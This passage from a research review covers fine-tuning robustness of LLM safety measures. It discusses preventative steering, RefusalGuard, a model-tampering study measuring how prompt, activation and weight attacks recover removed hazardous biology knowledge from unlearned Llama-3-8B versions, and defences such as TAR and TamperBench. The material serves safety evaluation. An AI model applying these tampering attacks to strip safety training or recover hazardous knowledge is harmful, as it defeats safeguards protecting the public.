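A more direct approach would apply preventative steering to refusal itself. The developer would suppress the refusal direction during the later training, so that the weights don't need to learn to suppress it, and stop afterwards. Too much suppression might cause over-refusal, for the same reason that adding 6 in the example pushes $a$ below its starting value. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues tried this. *RefusalGuard* instead preserves the structure in the activations that supports refusal while the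 model trains. It reports that when models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, this kept them much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, with competitive accuracy on the mathematics.

### Does activation robustness predict weight robustness?

Resistance to latent perturbations would be valuable for open models if it also protected them against fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest test of this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, then tried to recover it through prompts, activation perturbations and changes to the weights. For three of the methods, the table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge. Guessing would give 25%. RMU is a standard unlearning method, and the third row adds latent adversarial training to it.

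| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversary | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Adding the latent adversary didn't help. The strongest attack restored about as much knowledge with it (32 points) as without it (31 points). Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the adversary made knowledge a little harder to recover in a different model, so the effect may depend on the model or the unlearning method.

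TAR, which simulates fine-tuning during training, was the only method that withstood brief fine-tuning. But it had also left the model barely able to write, cutting its conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of protection.

Che and colleagues also compared the attacks across 65 versions of the model. Activation attacks tended to succeed on the same versions as prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology texts showed a different pattern of success, and its two main forms were less similar to each other than activation attacks were to prompt attacks. So a model's resistance to latent perturbations helps predict its resistance to prompt attacks, but is much less informative about its resistance to fine-tuning. The link with prompt attacks was weaker for a set of private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute.

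Fine-tuning was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. The better of its two forms recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions, and it matched or beat the institute's attacks in 60. A developer could therefore use it to estimate how badly a model might fail against unfamiliar prompts, even if nobody outside the company ever has the weights.

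The 65 versions provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because 64 of them are successive stages of eight training runs on the same base model. The results also concern removed knowledge, which may behave differently from refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the tests on nine versions trained to refuse or comply, including one with latent adversarial training. Attacks that changed activations or weights could defeat every safety-trained version, but nine versions were too few to show whether resistance to one kind of attack predicts resistance to another.

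### Who runs the later training?

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service controls the procedure, even though customers supply the data. It can add or ablate a direction at every step, stop before the protection wears off, and test the model again before releasing it. It has to know which traits to guard against, but it can partly check in advance which vectors will help. Grant and colleagues measured the training signal on the original model and correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would help against sycophancy, while a sycophancy vector would do little against "evil". The check isn't fully reliable, since it also looked favourable for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering barely worked.

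Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without concept ablation or preventative steering, so these methods give no protection unless the developer used them in earlier training and their effects persist. Only defences built into the weights still apply, and they have to survive whatever training that person chooses. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, and provides a common set of tests that measure both safety and usefulness after tampering.

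Many people who fine-tune open models don't want to remove their safety training. For them, a defence that fails against a determined attacker could still prevent accidental damage. *Vaccine* offers little evidence about this case, because harmless data did little damage in its experiments. A better test would start with an ordinary model and a prepared model that are equally safe, then fine-tune both on harmless data that reliably weakens the ordinary model's refusals.
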